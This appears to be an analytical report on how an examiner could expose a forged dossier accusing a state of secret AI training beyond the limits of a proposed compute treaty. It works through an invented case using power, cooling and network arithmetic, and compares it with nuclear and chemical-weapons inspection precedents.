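# Fabricated evidence that a state is running prohibited AI training, and how to expose it

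## What an AI agreement would forbid and what evidence it would rest on

An AI training limit is a proposed arms-control rule under which states would agree that nobody under their jurisdiction may train an AI model with more than a set amount of computation. A training run would be prohibited if it exceeded that limit or took place at a site the state had not declared. Any such agreement needs a way to catch violators, and a dishonest government could abuse that process. If such a government wanted sanctions on a rival, or an excuse to leave the agreement, it could forge computer logs, satellite images or purchase records and present them as proof of a secret run.

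In this report, the dossier is the whole body of evidence, and an exhibit is a single item in it. The accuser presents the dossier, the accused state is the one it names, and the examiner is the person or body that decides whether it is genuine. Nobody has yet had to make that decision about AI training, because no ban is in force and no forged evidence of a prohibited run has come to light. The closest experience comes from nuclear inspection, faked war imagery, computer forensics and machine learning experiments, and it applies to AI only by analogy.

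### The talks between the United States and China

The United States and China, whose consent would matter most, are talking about AI, but nothing they have announced would limit training. In September 2026 they held their first dialogue on AI within their economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general) and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, so it is also unclear whether a charge of secret training would qualify.

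The agenda since then has been modest. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release; President Trump had already said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. When Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen in November, he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Xi called for the technology to stay under human control, according to *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two did agree that humans should take part in any military decision that involves AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). The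 presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December, with tariffs as the main unresolved issue.

As of December 2026, no treaty limits AI training, so the terms of a ban have to come from a proposal. One detailed proposal exists, but its numbers are hard to interpret without some idea of what training involves.

### How training works

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, its weights, together with a fairly short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. They start out random, and training adjusts them.

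In outline, each step of training a language model begins with the software taking a batch of text, having the model predict each next fragment of a word, and scoring how wrong the predictions were. This score is called the loss. The software then works out, for every weight, whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the loss, and moves the weight a little in that direction. A large run repeats this with new batches hundreds of thousands of times or more, over weeks or months, and the loss falls quickly at first and then slowly. Engineers periodically save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, so that they don't lose the whole run in a crash, and the software writes a log as it goes. The order of the data, the settings and the checkpoints together make up the training transcript, which is the closest thing to a full record of how a model was made.

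The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers that it takes. Each operation is a FLOP, and computing speed is measured in FLOP per second. Training takes so many operations that ordinary processors are too slow, so developers use specialised chips that carry out thousands of multiplications at once. The usual standard for comparison is Nvidia's H100, which performs about 990 trillion FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, where each number takes up 16 binary digits. One H100-equivalent is that much computing capacity, whatever chip supplies it.

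A data centre houses thousands of these chips, powers and cools them, and links them with cables fast enough for all of them to work on one model. The same chips and building can also run a finished model for users, which is called inference. A hall full of busy AI chips therefore doesn't prove that training is happening, which causes much of the examiner's difficulty.

### The limits in the draft agreement

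*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out the text of a treaty that a coalition led by the United States and China would run. The institute expects superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task) to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not exist. Other drafters would surely choose different numbers, but the definitions in this text are exact enough for an examiner to check an accusation against them.

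| Limit | Level | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Strict Threshold | 10^24 FLOP | No training run may exceed it |
| Strict Post-training Threshold | 10^23 FLOP | No further training of an already trained model may exceed it |
| Monitored Threshold | 10^22 FLOP | Runs above it need prior approval and monitoring |
| Covered chip cluster | More than 16 H100-equivalents | The chips must sit in a declared, monitored facility |

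The cluster limit is low enough that someone with a lawful, unmonitored set of chips could hardly reach the FLOP level at which training is banned. On assumptions that Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic, 16 H100s would reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days but would need two years to reach the ban at 10^24. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would come near the cluster limit by accident. A state couldn't escape the limit just by spreading its chips over several rooms, because chips count as one cluster if they share a location, if the links between machines add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work over a network on the same task.

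The draft bans training above a level of compute that companies had already exceeded when it appeared. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP. The draft restricts only further training of those models, so possessing a very large model would not by itself be a violation. An accuser would have to show that somebody trained it after the ban began.

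An accused state would also find it hard to plead good intentions. Under the draft's definitions, unauthorised AI development beyond the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". The accused would have to argue that the run never happened or was smaller than alleged. Enforcement would begin with diplomatic pressure and sanctions and could escalate to physically disrupting a project. A rival could therefore gain a great deal from a successful frame-up.

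### What the evidence is and who holds it

In arms control, verification means checking that the parties comply with an agreement. Scher and colleagues would combine supply-chain tracking, mandatory reports, power monitoring, open-source research, interviews with AI researchers, whistleblowers, and challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a suspected site at another party's request. They would also use national technical means, a treaty term for a state's own satellites, signals collection and other remote sensing. Very different parties would hold the originals of this evidence.

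| Evidence | What it bears on | Who holds the original |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and thermal images | Whether a building exists, and signs that it is running | States with satellites; commercial imagery companies |
| Electricity records | How much power a site drew, and when | The site's operator; the grid company |
| Chip registers, sales and shipping papers | How many chips went where | Chip makers, distributors and customs offices; the state that files the register |
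| Training code, data, logs and checkpoints | What computation took place | The developer; for approved runs, the treaty body may have seen them |
| Telemetry (routine readings of a chip's power draw, temperature and utilisation) | How hard the chips worked | The data centre's operator |
| Attestation reports | Which chips were present and what software they ran | The operator; the chip maker supplies the means of checking |
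| Inspection findings | What was on the site on the day of the visit | The treaty body |
| Testimony | Who did what, and why | Engineers, contractors, whistleblowers |

Remote methods detect large data centres more easily than small ones. Scher and colleagues consider data centres above 100,000 H100-equivalents hard to hide and think intelligence services can probably track those of around 10,000. They are unsure about those of 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. These are judgements that no trial has tested. If they are about right, an accuser has to explain why no other state noticed an alleged site that is very large, or how a tiny one did so much work with so few chips.

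Much of the evidence consists of computer files, which anyone can edit. Two tools from cryptography help. The first is the hash, a short digital fingerprint that a standard formula computes from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing even one comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches a given hash. An operator can therefore commit to a record without revealing it. Suppose a data centre lodges the hash of its power records with the treaty body every night. The treaty body learns almost nothing about the contents, but if the operator later produces an altered version, the hashes will not match. A commitment does not show that the records were accurate to begin with, since an operator could invent the figures before lodging their hash.

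The other tool is the digital signature. The signer keeps a secret number, the private key, and publishes a matching public key. The signer computes a signature from the file's hash and the private key, and anyone with the public key can check it. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this file, but not that the key was still under its owner's control. In an attestation report, a chip uses its own private key to sign a statement identifying its hardware and software. Scher and colleagues did not think such methods were ready for a treaty to rely on. They wrote that remote attestation was at an early stage and that its users could probably get around it if nobody knew where the chips were. They took two to five years as the best estimate of the time needed to develop chip-level controls that could withstand a capable state. Until such controls are ready,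 they want inspectors to be physically present with the machines.

### A hidden run and an invented one

Most writing on verification is about a cheat who hides a training run. Scher and colleagues, for example, focus on the difficulty of giving each party justified confidence that another is not running a secret project on undeclared chips. The worst error there is to miss a real run, so it makes sense to collect even slight grounds for suspicion from every source. In a framing case, the accuser has invented the run, and the worst error is to believe in it. A system that collects even slight grounds for suspicion then helps the forger, who can feed a false document to a whistleblower channel or pass it off as the product of a spy's work.

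The possibility of fabrication also makes it harder for an examiner to decide whom to trust. At the outset, the examiner does not know whether the accused state hid a run or the accuser invented one. The accuser has picked the exhibits, and the records that could clear the accused state are in its own data centre, where a guilty state would have doctored them. Records from third parties with no stake in the dispute, such as a grid company in another country or a commercial satellite firm, are therefore stronger evidence than anything either side can supply.

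The draft allows the United States and China to verify compliance through their own separate efforts, which is realistic, since neither would accept less. But intelligence services seldom explain how they obtained a document, so an examiner may well receive a copy of a copy with no account of its origin. If the accuser refuses to explain, the examiner can't tell from the refusal whether the accuser is protecting a source or has none.

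In one respect, an examiner is better placed to expose an invented training run than to find a hidden one, because the forger has to manufacture traces rather than suppress them. A sizable real run leaves traces in the separate records of many parties, such as the utility, the shipping agent, the chip maker and the operator of a satellite that passed overhead. The forger has to make the exhibits agree with each other and with records the forger has never seen.

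### An invented dossier

The case that follows is invented, as are both of the states in it. Suppose that an agreement with the draft's thresholds is in force. State A alleges that State B ran 10,000 H100s for 90 days, from 1 March to 29 May, and trained a model with about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, a total those chips could reach if they averaged some 40 percent of their rated speed. That is thirty times the Strict Threshold, so the run would be a violation whether or not State B had declared the site. In support State A hands over six exhibits:

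1. a satellite image of the data centre where the run allegedly took place;
2. a power log, offered as the record of the site's electricity use over the 90 days;
3. a training log, offered as the file that the training software wrote during the run;
4. a set of attestation reports, offered as signed statements from the chips;
5. a weights file, offered as the finished model;
6. invoices for the purchase of the chips.

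The alleged site has 10,000 chips, which makes it about the smallest that Scher and colleagues expect intelligence services to be able to track, so other states' silence would be only weak evidence in State B's favour. The image, the power log and the invoices could be genuine if State B owns a data centre that serves a lawful older model to its users. State A would then have had to forge only the documents that make this inference look like training.

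## What to secure when an accusation arrives

State A could change its dossier after handing it over, and State B could change the relevant records, so the examiner secures both early. As soon as the files arrive, the examiner computes a hash of each one and gives the hashes to a neutral third party. If State B later finds a mistake in the dossier's power log, State A can't pass off a corrected version as the original.

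### Claims, originals and custody

Next the examiner breaks the dossier into separate factual claims. State A makes four claims about the satellite image alone, which are that it shows the building at the stated coordinates, that a satellite took it on the stated date, that nobody has altered it, and that the heat it shows comes from busy chips. Any of these can be false while the rest are true, and different people hold the records that would settle them.

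State A has to show that the chips were training a model, not serving one to users, and either that the total passed the limit of 10^24 FLOP or that State B never declared the site. The exact size of the run matters less. Even if State A overstated it tenfold, the true figure of 3 × 10^24 FLOP would still be three times the limit.

If the accusation is vague, the examiner should send it back and ask for a place, a date and the rule allegedly broken, because each of these can be checked and found wrong. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a model. Its annex *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* requires a state that wants an inspection to name the provisions it thinks another state has broken, describe the suspected breach and supply the information behind its concern. The state should also give the site's coordinates, if possible to the nearest second, which is about 30 metres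 on the ground.

The examiner then asks for the original training log, as the software wrote it, because a screenshot has no file dates and includes only the lines that somebody chose to capture. For the image, the examiner asks for the satellite company's full data file, with its record of time and position, because a cropped picture in a slide leaves out details that a forger might have got wrong.

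In a comparable nuclear dispute in the 2000s, member states gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries keep nuclear material in peaceful use, documents about weapons research that Iran had allegedly carried out. Iran called them forgeries. One was a copy of a letter with handwritten notes that mentioned people whom other documents named as participants. According to Common Dreams' *IAEA Conceals Evidence Iran Documents Were Forged* (2009), an article that sides with Iran, the Iranian ambassador showed IAEA officials the original letter in Tehran in January 2008, and it had no notes on it.

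This doesn't prove forgery. Somebody could have added the notes to incriminate Iran, or an Iranian official could have written them on one copy while another stayed clean in a file. To decide between these explanations, an examiner would want to test the ink and handwriting on the original annotated sheet. *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the IAEA Board* said that the agency had received much of the material only in electronic form.

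For every item, the examiner also records who made, copied and held it, and on which dates. State A may refuse to name the agent who obtained the power log, but it can still give the day its intelligence service received the file and any hash the service computed then. If the record leaves weeks unexplained, somebody could have edited the file during that time.

### Preservation requests

While State A looks for its originals, the examiner asks State B, the grid company, the satellite companies and the chip maker to keep theirs. These requests should be much wider than the accusation. If the examiner asks only for one site's electricity readings from 1 March to 29 May, a guilty State B learns exactly what to doctor, and a dishonest State A with access to the grid company's computers learns what it still has to plant there. A request for eighteen months of readings from every large data centre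 in the country reveals much less. The examiner should also send the requests quickly, because operators routinely overwrite detailed readings to save space.

State B may reasonably object that such records are full of secrets. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argued that information about how a computing cluster works could reveal how fast a state can mobilise its chips, where its bottlenecks are and which facilities do national security work. But a preservation request lets State B keep its files and lodge only their hashes, and the examiner can ask later for the few files that matter. Lodging the hashes the same day, if possible, leaves State B little time to doctor its records in response to the accusation, although it could have doctored them beforehand.

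Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the treaty's technical body could have its own tamper-proof cameras and power meters at a declared site. The examiner should secure any recordings from this equipment first, since neither State A nor State B has had custody of them.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the chemical weapons treaty, advised the Syrian authorities to safeguard undeclared items where they lay on a military base, because some might count as chemical weapons. Poor security delayed the inspectors, who reached the base only on 27 January 2026 (OPCW, 2026). The request depended on Syrian cooperation. An examiner of an AI dossier would also depend on cooperation, because Articles X to XII of the draft, which cover inspections, disputes and enforcement, impose no duty to preserve records, though one would be worth adding.

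### Four kinds of false exhibit

The requests also have to be broad because the examiner doesn't yet know how an exhibit might be false, and different records expose different kinds of falsehood.

| Kind | Possible example in State A's dossier | How it tends to fail | What to secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made from nothing | An invoice for a sale that never happened | The seller, the bank and the carrier have no matching entry | Third parties' complete ledgers |
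| Altered from something genuine | A real power log with the readings raised | An unaltered version survives elsewhere | The operator's and the grid company's own copies |
| Genuine but wrongly labelled | A real image of the site from another year | The provider's records give a different place or date | The image provider's archive |
| Planted in the accused state's real systems | A training log that an intruder left on State B's server | Older backups lack the file, or access records show the intruder | Backups and access records |

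An exhibit invented from scratch is the easiest to disprove with outside records, because its maker had to make up every name, number and date. Such records exposed the forged papers about an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger in 2003. An altered exhibit is harder to disprove because most of it is true. If an examiner checks ten details of a doctored power log and all ten are right, the forger may have left those ten alone. The details to check are the ones that would make an innocent record incriminating.

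A search for tampering won't expose a genuine file that has been wrongly labelled. State A could take an unaltered log of 10,000 chips serving a lawful model and describe it as a log of training. The examiner therefore has to test State A's description of a file separately from the file itself.

When evidence is planted, the usual precautions can help the forger. Inspectors may find the file on State B's own machine and keep a faultless record of custody from then on, but that record doesn't show how the file got there. The backups and access records from before the inspection matter most, and State B should commit to them before anyone tells it what the inspectors have found.

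A dossier can mix all of these with genuine material. Exposing the invoices as forgeries would damage State A's credibility but wouldn't show that the training run never happened.

### The time available

Under the draft, State B would have 36 hours to acknowledge State A's concern and 5 days to clarify it. If State A wasn't satisfied with the answer, it could ask the treaty's Executive Council to help, and the council could call for a challenge inspection. State B would then have 24 hours to open the site. Scher and colleagues took the outline of this process from Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention and shortened the time for clarification because digital developments spread quickly.

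| Step | Draft AI agreement | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Clarification by the accused state | Within 5 days | Within 10 days |
| Decision to inspect | The council must agree by consensus | The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it within 12 hours |
| Access to the site | Within 24 hours of the council's call | Within 108 hours of the team's arrival in the country, after at least 12 hours' notice |
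| Unfounded accusation | No penalty in Articles X to XII | The council reviews the request for abuse and may consider charging the accuser for the inspection |

The draft's five-day limit is short for a government that has to get its answers from private companies. When another state asks the United States for clarification about chemical weapons, American firms have five working days to answer the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which collects the information. With a weekend in between, that step alone would exceed the draft's limit.

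While State B prepares to open the site, officials may watch it and inspect people and vehicles as they leave. This should stop anyone from removing 10,000 chips, but not from deleting files, so the preservation requests need to go out before the council meets. The chemical weapons rules give an inspected state longer to prepare and let it shroud sensitive equipment and log off its computers, which hold most of the evidence in a data centre. The draft gives the state less time to prepare, but that alone wouldn't solve this problem. Inspectors would also need a right to copy records, or at least to hash them.

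The two treaties also differ in who can block an inspection. The draft's council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and either could refuse an inspection. State B, if it were a member, could therefore block an inspection of its own site, and State A could block one that would clear State B. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, neither the accuser nor the accused votes, and the council may stop a request only if it finds it "frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope" of the treaty. This rule removes obvious harassment, but a competent forgery would not look frivolous after 12 hours, so it would probably get through and the inspection itself would have to expose it.

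After an inspection, the council can recommend measures against a state that abused its right to request one, but the only penalty Article IX mentions is paying some of the inspection's cost. That cost is small compared with the chance to bring sanctions on a rival. If Daley is right about what data centre records can reveal, an accuser might even benefit from an inspection that clears the accused.

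Nobody knows how well these safeguards work. No state had requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) still describes the right as unused. The OPCW warned that missing paperwork could seriously slow a team down, and 51 of the 193 parties hadn't named the point where inspectors should enter the country. In November 2026 the organisation was also missing a quarter of its annual budget, largely because of unpaid American contributions (Deutsch, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, 2026). An AI treaty with tighter deadlines would need its visas, flights and funds arranged in advance.

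States do use the clarification procedure, but a reply within the deadline can leave the dispute unsettled. In February 2026 five European countries announced that samples from the body of Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader who died in prison in 2024, contained a poison found in dart frogs. They formally requested clarification on 5 March, and Russia replied on 13 March, within the ten days allowed. The OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524 (dated 4 May 2026)* (2026) shows that France was still writing to the council about the matter on 4 May.

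State A might not wait for an answer. Article XII of the draft allows a state to take "protective actions", from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware, if there is "credible evidence" that another state is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the agreement. The article doesn't define credible evidence or require an examiner's finding first. Sanctions would normally come first, except in emergencies, and the council may review each action only after it is over. Scher and colleagues hope their deadlines are short enough for states to wait for a ruling.

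The wording of Article XII gives State B one argument against an immediate strike. The article applies to a state that is carrying out forbidden work or is about to. State A's dossier describes a run that ended on 29 May, so State A would also need evidence that State B was continuing the work or was about to deploy the result. The examiner should list this as a separate claim and give an early interim opinion on it, because a mistake could lead to deaths.

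### Showing the accused state the exhibits

Russia responded to the 2026 accusation by demanding "concrete data" (Antonov and Light, 2026, *Russia tells European nations who accuse it of poisoning Navalny*). After Navalny's earlier poisoning in 2020, it had similarly invoked Article IX to ask Germany for test results and samples within ten days (Interfax, *Moscow demands Berlin provide all info on Navalny case within 10 days*). Guilty and innocent states both have reason to ask for the evidence, so an examiner can infer very little from the request.

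If State B is innocent, however, the exhibits can help it show that the evidence is fabricated. Its engineers would know if the serial numbers on the invoices belonged to chips they had never owned, or if half the building was shut for repairs in April. Without the exhibits, State B can only deny everything, which a guilty state would also do.

State A may have an honest reason to refuse, because State B might work out from the power log which employee leaked it. Inspectors need such sources. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. Agencies that lose agents this way will share less.

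In the Iranian case, ElBaradei told the IAEA's board that the agency did not have permission to give Iran copies of the documents. In a separate statement with the same title, he urged the states that had supplied the documents to allow it. He also asked Iran to clarify which information was correct and which, as Iran claimed, was fabricated. That is hard to do properly without copies to take away and study.

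The examiner can resolve much of the conflict over disclosure by having State B lodge hashes of its records before it sees the exhibits. State B can then no longer tailor its records to them, and the main remaining objection to disclosure is the danger to State A's source. Some exhibits, such as commercial satellite images, pose no such danger. For others, the examiner can give State B daily totals from the power log instead of the whole file, or let State B's engineers read an exhibit in a closed session, which the draft allows the council to convene. If State A still refuses disclosure and won't produce an original either, the examiner can check the exhibit against outside records but shouldn't rest a finding on it alone.

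One clause in the draft would upset this order by requiring the technical body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. If State B were either country, it would be entitled to the dossier as soon as the technical body had it, a right no other accused state would have. An examiner working for that body would therefore have to collect State B's hashes before accepting State A's files.

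## Whether the claimed chips, power, cooling and staff fit together

While the operators look for their original records, the examiner can check whether the numbers in the dossier agree with each other. This needs no cooperation from either state and takes perhaps an afternoon. Suppose State A's power log shows the site drawing a steady 6 megawatts (MW) throughout the alleged 90-day run on 10,000 H100s.

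### The size of the run

To find the total computation in a run, the examiner multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, their utilisation and the running time in seconds. Utilisation here means the fraction of peak arithmetic speed that the chips achieve on average. It is well below 1 in practice, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. Ninety days is 7.776 million seconds, so State A's figures give

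10,000 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (7.776 × 10^6) ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP,

which agrees with the total in the accusation.

Utilisation is the least certain of the four numbers. Scher and colleagues assumed 50 percent when they estimated the cost of training runs. An examiner might reasonably accept anything from 30 to 50 percent, which would put the total between 2.3 × 10^25 and 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP, so a discrepancy of a quarter between two exhibits means little. A total of 10^26 FLOP would require the chips to run at 130 percent of their rated 16-bit speed, but the examiner should ask about precision before calling the claim impossible. The H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so at 8 bits the same total would need only 65 percent utilisation, which is suspicious but possible.

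"Utilisation" has another meaning that can mislead an examiner. The *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) assumes 80 percent utilisation for training servers, but it counts a server in active training as almost fully used, whatever share of its peak arithmetic speed it achieves. Using that 80 percent in the formula above would double the estimated size of the run.

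Two other exhibits offer a second route to the total. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per weight for every word fragment it reads. If State A's weights file contains 400 billion weights, the training log should end after about 13 trillion fragments. A log that stopped at 1 trillion would describe a run about a thirteenth of the alleged size. (Some models use only part of their weights for each fragment, and for those the examiner counts only the weights in use.)

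### The electricity it would take

The chips account for about half of a server's rated power. *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024) puts an H100 with its share of the server at 1,275 watts, of which the chip takes 700. Switches, storage and management servers raise the total to 1,389 watts per chip, or 13.9 MW for 10,000 chips. If cooling, lighting and losses in the power supply add 30 percent, the site draws 18 MW and uses 39 gigawatt-hours (GWh) in 90 days.

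The overhead factor depends on the building. According to Patel and colleagues, most AI data centre designs aim for less than 1.3, Google claims less than 1.1 for some sites, and 1.5 or 1.6 is typical where companies rent space. The research organisation Epoch AI uses 1.4 for large AI sites at peak load and has elsewhere cited an average of 1.14 for specialised AI sites in 2023. A range of 1.1 to 1.5 covers most of these.

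These server figures are ratings, and real servers draw less. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) combined measurements from Brookhaven National Laboratory with published benchmark runs on as many as 64 servers. Each server held eight H100s and was rated at 10.2 kW, but the most demanding language-model runs averaged 7.7 to 7.8 kW. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (2024) recorded a peak of 8.4 kW in a stress test. At 7.7 kW per server, with the same allowance for switches and storage, the alleged run would draw about 14 MW.

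| Overhead factor | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site power, from ratings | 15 MW | 18 MW | 21 MW |
| Energy over 90 days, from ratings | 33 GWh | 39 GWh | 45 GWh |
| Site power, from measured servers | 12 MW | 14 MW | 16 MW |
| Energy over 90 days, from measured servers | 26 GWh | 30 GWh | 35 GWh |

An honest dossier could therefore contain any average between about 12 and 21 MW, and the lower part of that range is more likely.

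### Why the 6 MW log does not fit

Six megawatts shared among 10,000 chips is 600 watts each. Even with the lowest overhead factor, 1.1, only about 545 watts of that would reach the computing equipment. Switches and storage would take about 115 watts, leaving 430 for each chip and its share of the server. In the runs that Newkirk and colleagues analysed, heavy language-model training used about 960 watts on the same basis. Their least demanding run, which trained a small image classifier so inefficiently that the chips averaged 36 percent use, still used 575 watts.

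State A might reply that the operator had capped the chips' power to save electricity, which is common. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues, 2026) tested H100s under caps from 200 to 700 watts. Above 500 watts, each extra 100 watts improved performance by only about 10 percent, though the test used double-precision arithmetic and the percentages for AI training may differ. By the test's figures, capping every chip at 500 watts would save up to 2 MW across the site and reduce speed by about a sixth. That could explain a log of 11 or 12 MW. To get down to 6 MW, the operator would have to cap the chips far below 400 watts, where performance fell substantially in the test. State A would then have to give up either its claim of 10,000 chips or its claim of 40 percent utilisation.

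A better defence would be that the log is incomplete. Large data centres often have more than one grid connection, and two connections supplying 6 MW each would provide 12 MW. But State A presented the log as the record of the whole site, so it would have to withdraw that description and produce the log for the other connection.

If the log does cover the whole site, it could be a genuine record of something else. Smith and colleagues expect AI servers that answer users to run at about 20 percent utilisation by 2030, and they assume that an idle server draws 20 percent of its rated power. On those assumptions, and if power rises evenly with use, 10,000 H100s serving users would draw between 6 and 7.5 MW at overheads of 1.1 to 1.3. The logged power fits a lawful inference site in level, but it is too steady, because users' demand rises and falls over the day. *From Barrier to Bridge* (Bashir,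 Sherwood and colleagues, 2026) describes training power swinging within seconds as thousands of chips pause and resume together, though batteries can smooth these swings and hourly readings would average them out. A flat line at this level looks more like idle servers, which would draw 4 or 5 MW if each used the 1.8 kW measured at Brookhaven.

State B could still have carried out a prohibited run. At the measured power levels, 6 MW would run between 3,700 and 5,100 H100s, which could perform around 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, ten times the Strict Threshold. The mismatch shows that the log is not a record of the alleged run, and State A has to explain why it put them in the same dossier.

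### Heat, floor space, cables and staff

Nearly all the electricity a computer uses becomes heat, so the cooling plant at the alleged site would have to remove 11 to 14 MW continuously. If State A supplies an equipment list with chillers that can remove only 5 MW, either the list or the claimed number of chips is wrong. Surplus capacity proves nothing, because operators install spares. A satellite image may allow the examiner to count the cooling units, but the examiner would need the manufacturer's specifications to know their capacity.

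Some sites cool by evaporating water, and a litre absorbs about 2.4 megajoules as it evaporates. A site that relied entirely on evaporation would lose 400 to 500 cubic metres a day, or about 35,000 to 45,000 over the run. The local water company would have noticed that much use. Dry coolers use almost no water, however, so the examiner needs to find out which kind of cooling the site has before drawing conclusions from a small water bill.

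Floor space is a looser check, because only a very small building would contradict the accusation. Ten thousand chips fill 1,250 servers. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2024 that most rented data centres could supply only about 12 kW to a rack, enough for one such server, while halls designed for AI could supply 30 to 40 kW, enough for three. The site would therefore need between about 420 and 1,250 racks, which would cover 1,000 to 3,000 square metres at 2.5 square metres per rack, including the aisles. The computer hall is usually 30 to 40 percent of a data centre, so the whole building might measure 2,600 to 10,000 square metres.

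The network is more informative, because it helps show whether the chips could have trained a model together. Chips training a model must all exchange results at every step, whereas small groups of chips can serve users independently. If each H100 has its own network port and each switch has 64, a network that lets every chip communicate at full speed needs three layers, with about 780 switches and 30,000 links. The racks also have to be close together, within 30 metres of the centre of the network by Patel and colleagues' rule of thumb, because longer links need much more expensive optical parts.

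State A's invoices cover the chips. The examiner should ask who supplied the switches and cables, because someone inventing a purchase may leave them out. A real buyer might have ordered them separately, so their absence from the dossier is only a reason to ask. If inspectors later find 10,000 chips with very little network capacity between them, that would be stronger evidence against the accusation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes limits on such capacity as a promising way to permit inference while making large training runs inefficient. It also warns that advances in distributed training, which splits a run among separate clusters, could weaken these controls.

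Staffing is the weakest of these checks. Bashir and colleagues describe a training job with power demand on the scale of a city's as the work of "a handful of engineers". Papers about large models sometimes credit hundreds of contributors, but these lists include people who gathered data or tested the finished model, so they don't show how few people could carry out a run. The minimum for running the building is firmer, because keeping even one technician on duty for all 168 hours of a week takes four or five people. A claim by State A that two technicians were the site's entire staff for 90 days would be hard to believe. Names are more useful than headcounts because the examiner can ask to interview the people named.

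### The graph attributed to Iran

A 2012 dispute over a nuclear document shows what an examiner can and can't learn from numbers that don't fit. That November, the Associated Press published a graph leaked by officials from a country critical of Iran's nuclear programme. It presented the graph as a sign that Iranian scientists had simulated a 50-kiloton bomb, more than three times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. The Associated Press (2012) reported that the Farsi caption mentioned only changes in output and energy during a "power pulse".

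The graph had one curve for energy and another for power. Energy is power added up over time, so the two have to match, just as a data centre's megawatt-hours have to match its megawatts. In a critique quoted in LobeLog's *Say what?*, the physicists Yousaf Butt and Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress calculated that the energy curve implied a peak power of about 300 million kilotons per second, but the graph showed 17 trillion. They called this a nearly million-fold error, though the two figures differ by a factor of about 57,000. Taken literally, the power curve described an explosion of nearly 2 million kilotons, according to the Associated Press' *Supposed Iranian nuke graph off; UN still worried*, while the largest bomb ever tested yielded 57,000 kilotons.

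Butt and Dalnoki-Veress concluded that the graph was either careless analysis or an amateurish hoax. David Albright, who headed a think tank on nuclear proliferation, offered a simpler explanation, that the power axis was in joules per 10 nanoseconds instead of kilotons per second. That would give a yield of about 50 kilotons. His conversion works, since 17 trillion joules every 10 nanoseconds is about 400 million kilotons per second, close to the peak needed to match the energy curve.

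A senior diplomat familiar with the investigation told the Associated Press that the IAEA had noticed the flaw soon after it received the graph. The agency also had a spreadsheet, thought to be by the Iranian scientist Majid Shahriari, with data that gave the right yield. It suspected that he had simplified the graph for government officials. He had been killed two years earlier, so nobody could ask him. The article does not explain how the agency obtained the spreadsheet. If it came from the same source as the graph, a forger could have made both.

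In WMD Junction's *A Graphic Distraction*, Butt and Dalnoki-Veress accepted that a change of units would repair the error, but they still faulted the graph because the power took about 130 nanoseconds to peak, when a realistic model would take 30 or 40. They also argued that no analysis of the graph's content could reveal who had made it. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at MIT, suspected that its makers had adapted it from published work, according to Common Dreams (2012). Thielmann noted in *Is AP's "Iranian Graph" Explosive News?* that similar diagrams had been in print for decades. An Iranian scientist or a foreign forger could therefore have adapted one.

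The IAEA (2015) later concluded that Iran had modelled a nuclear explosive device on computers before 2004 and again between 2005 and 2009, though it called the calculations incomplete and fragmented. Iran denied that any such studies had taken place. The assessment's section on modelling doesn't mention the graph, so it doesn't show whether the graph was authentic. But the agency's findings contradict anyone who took the graph's wrong units as proof that the whole accusation was false.

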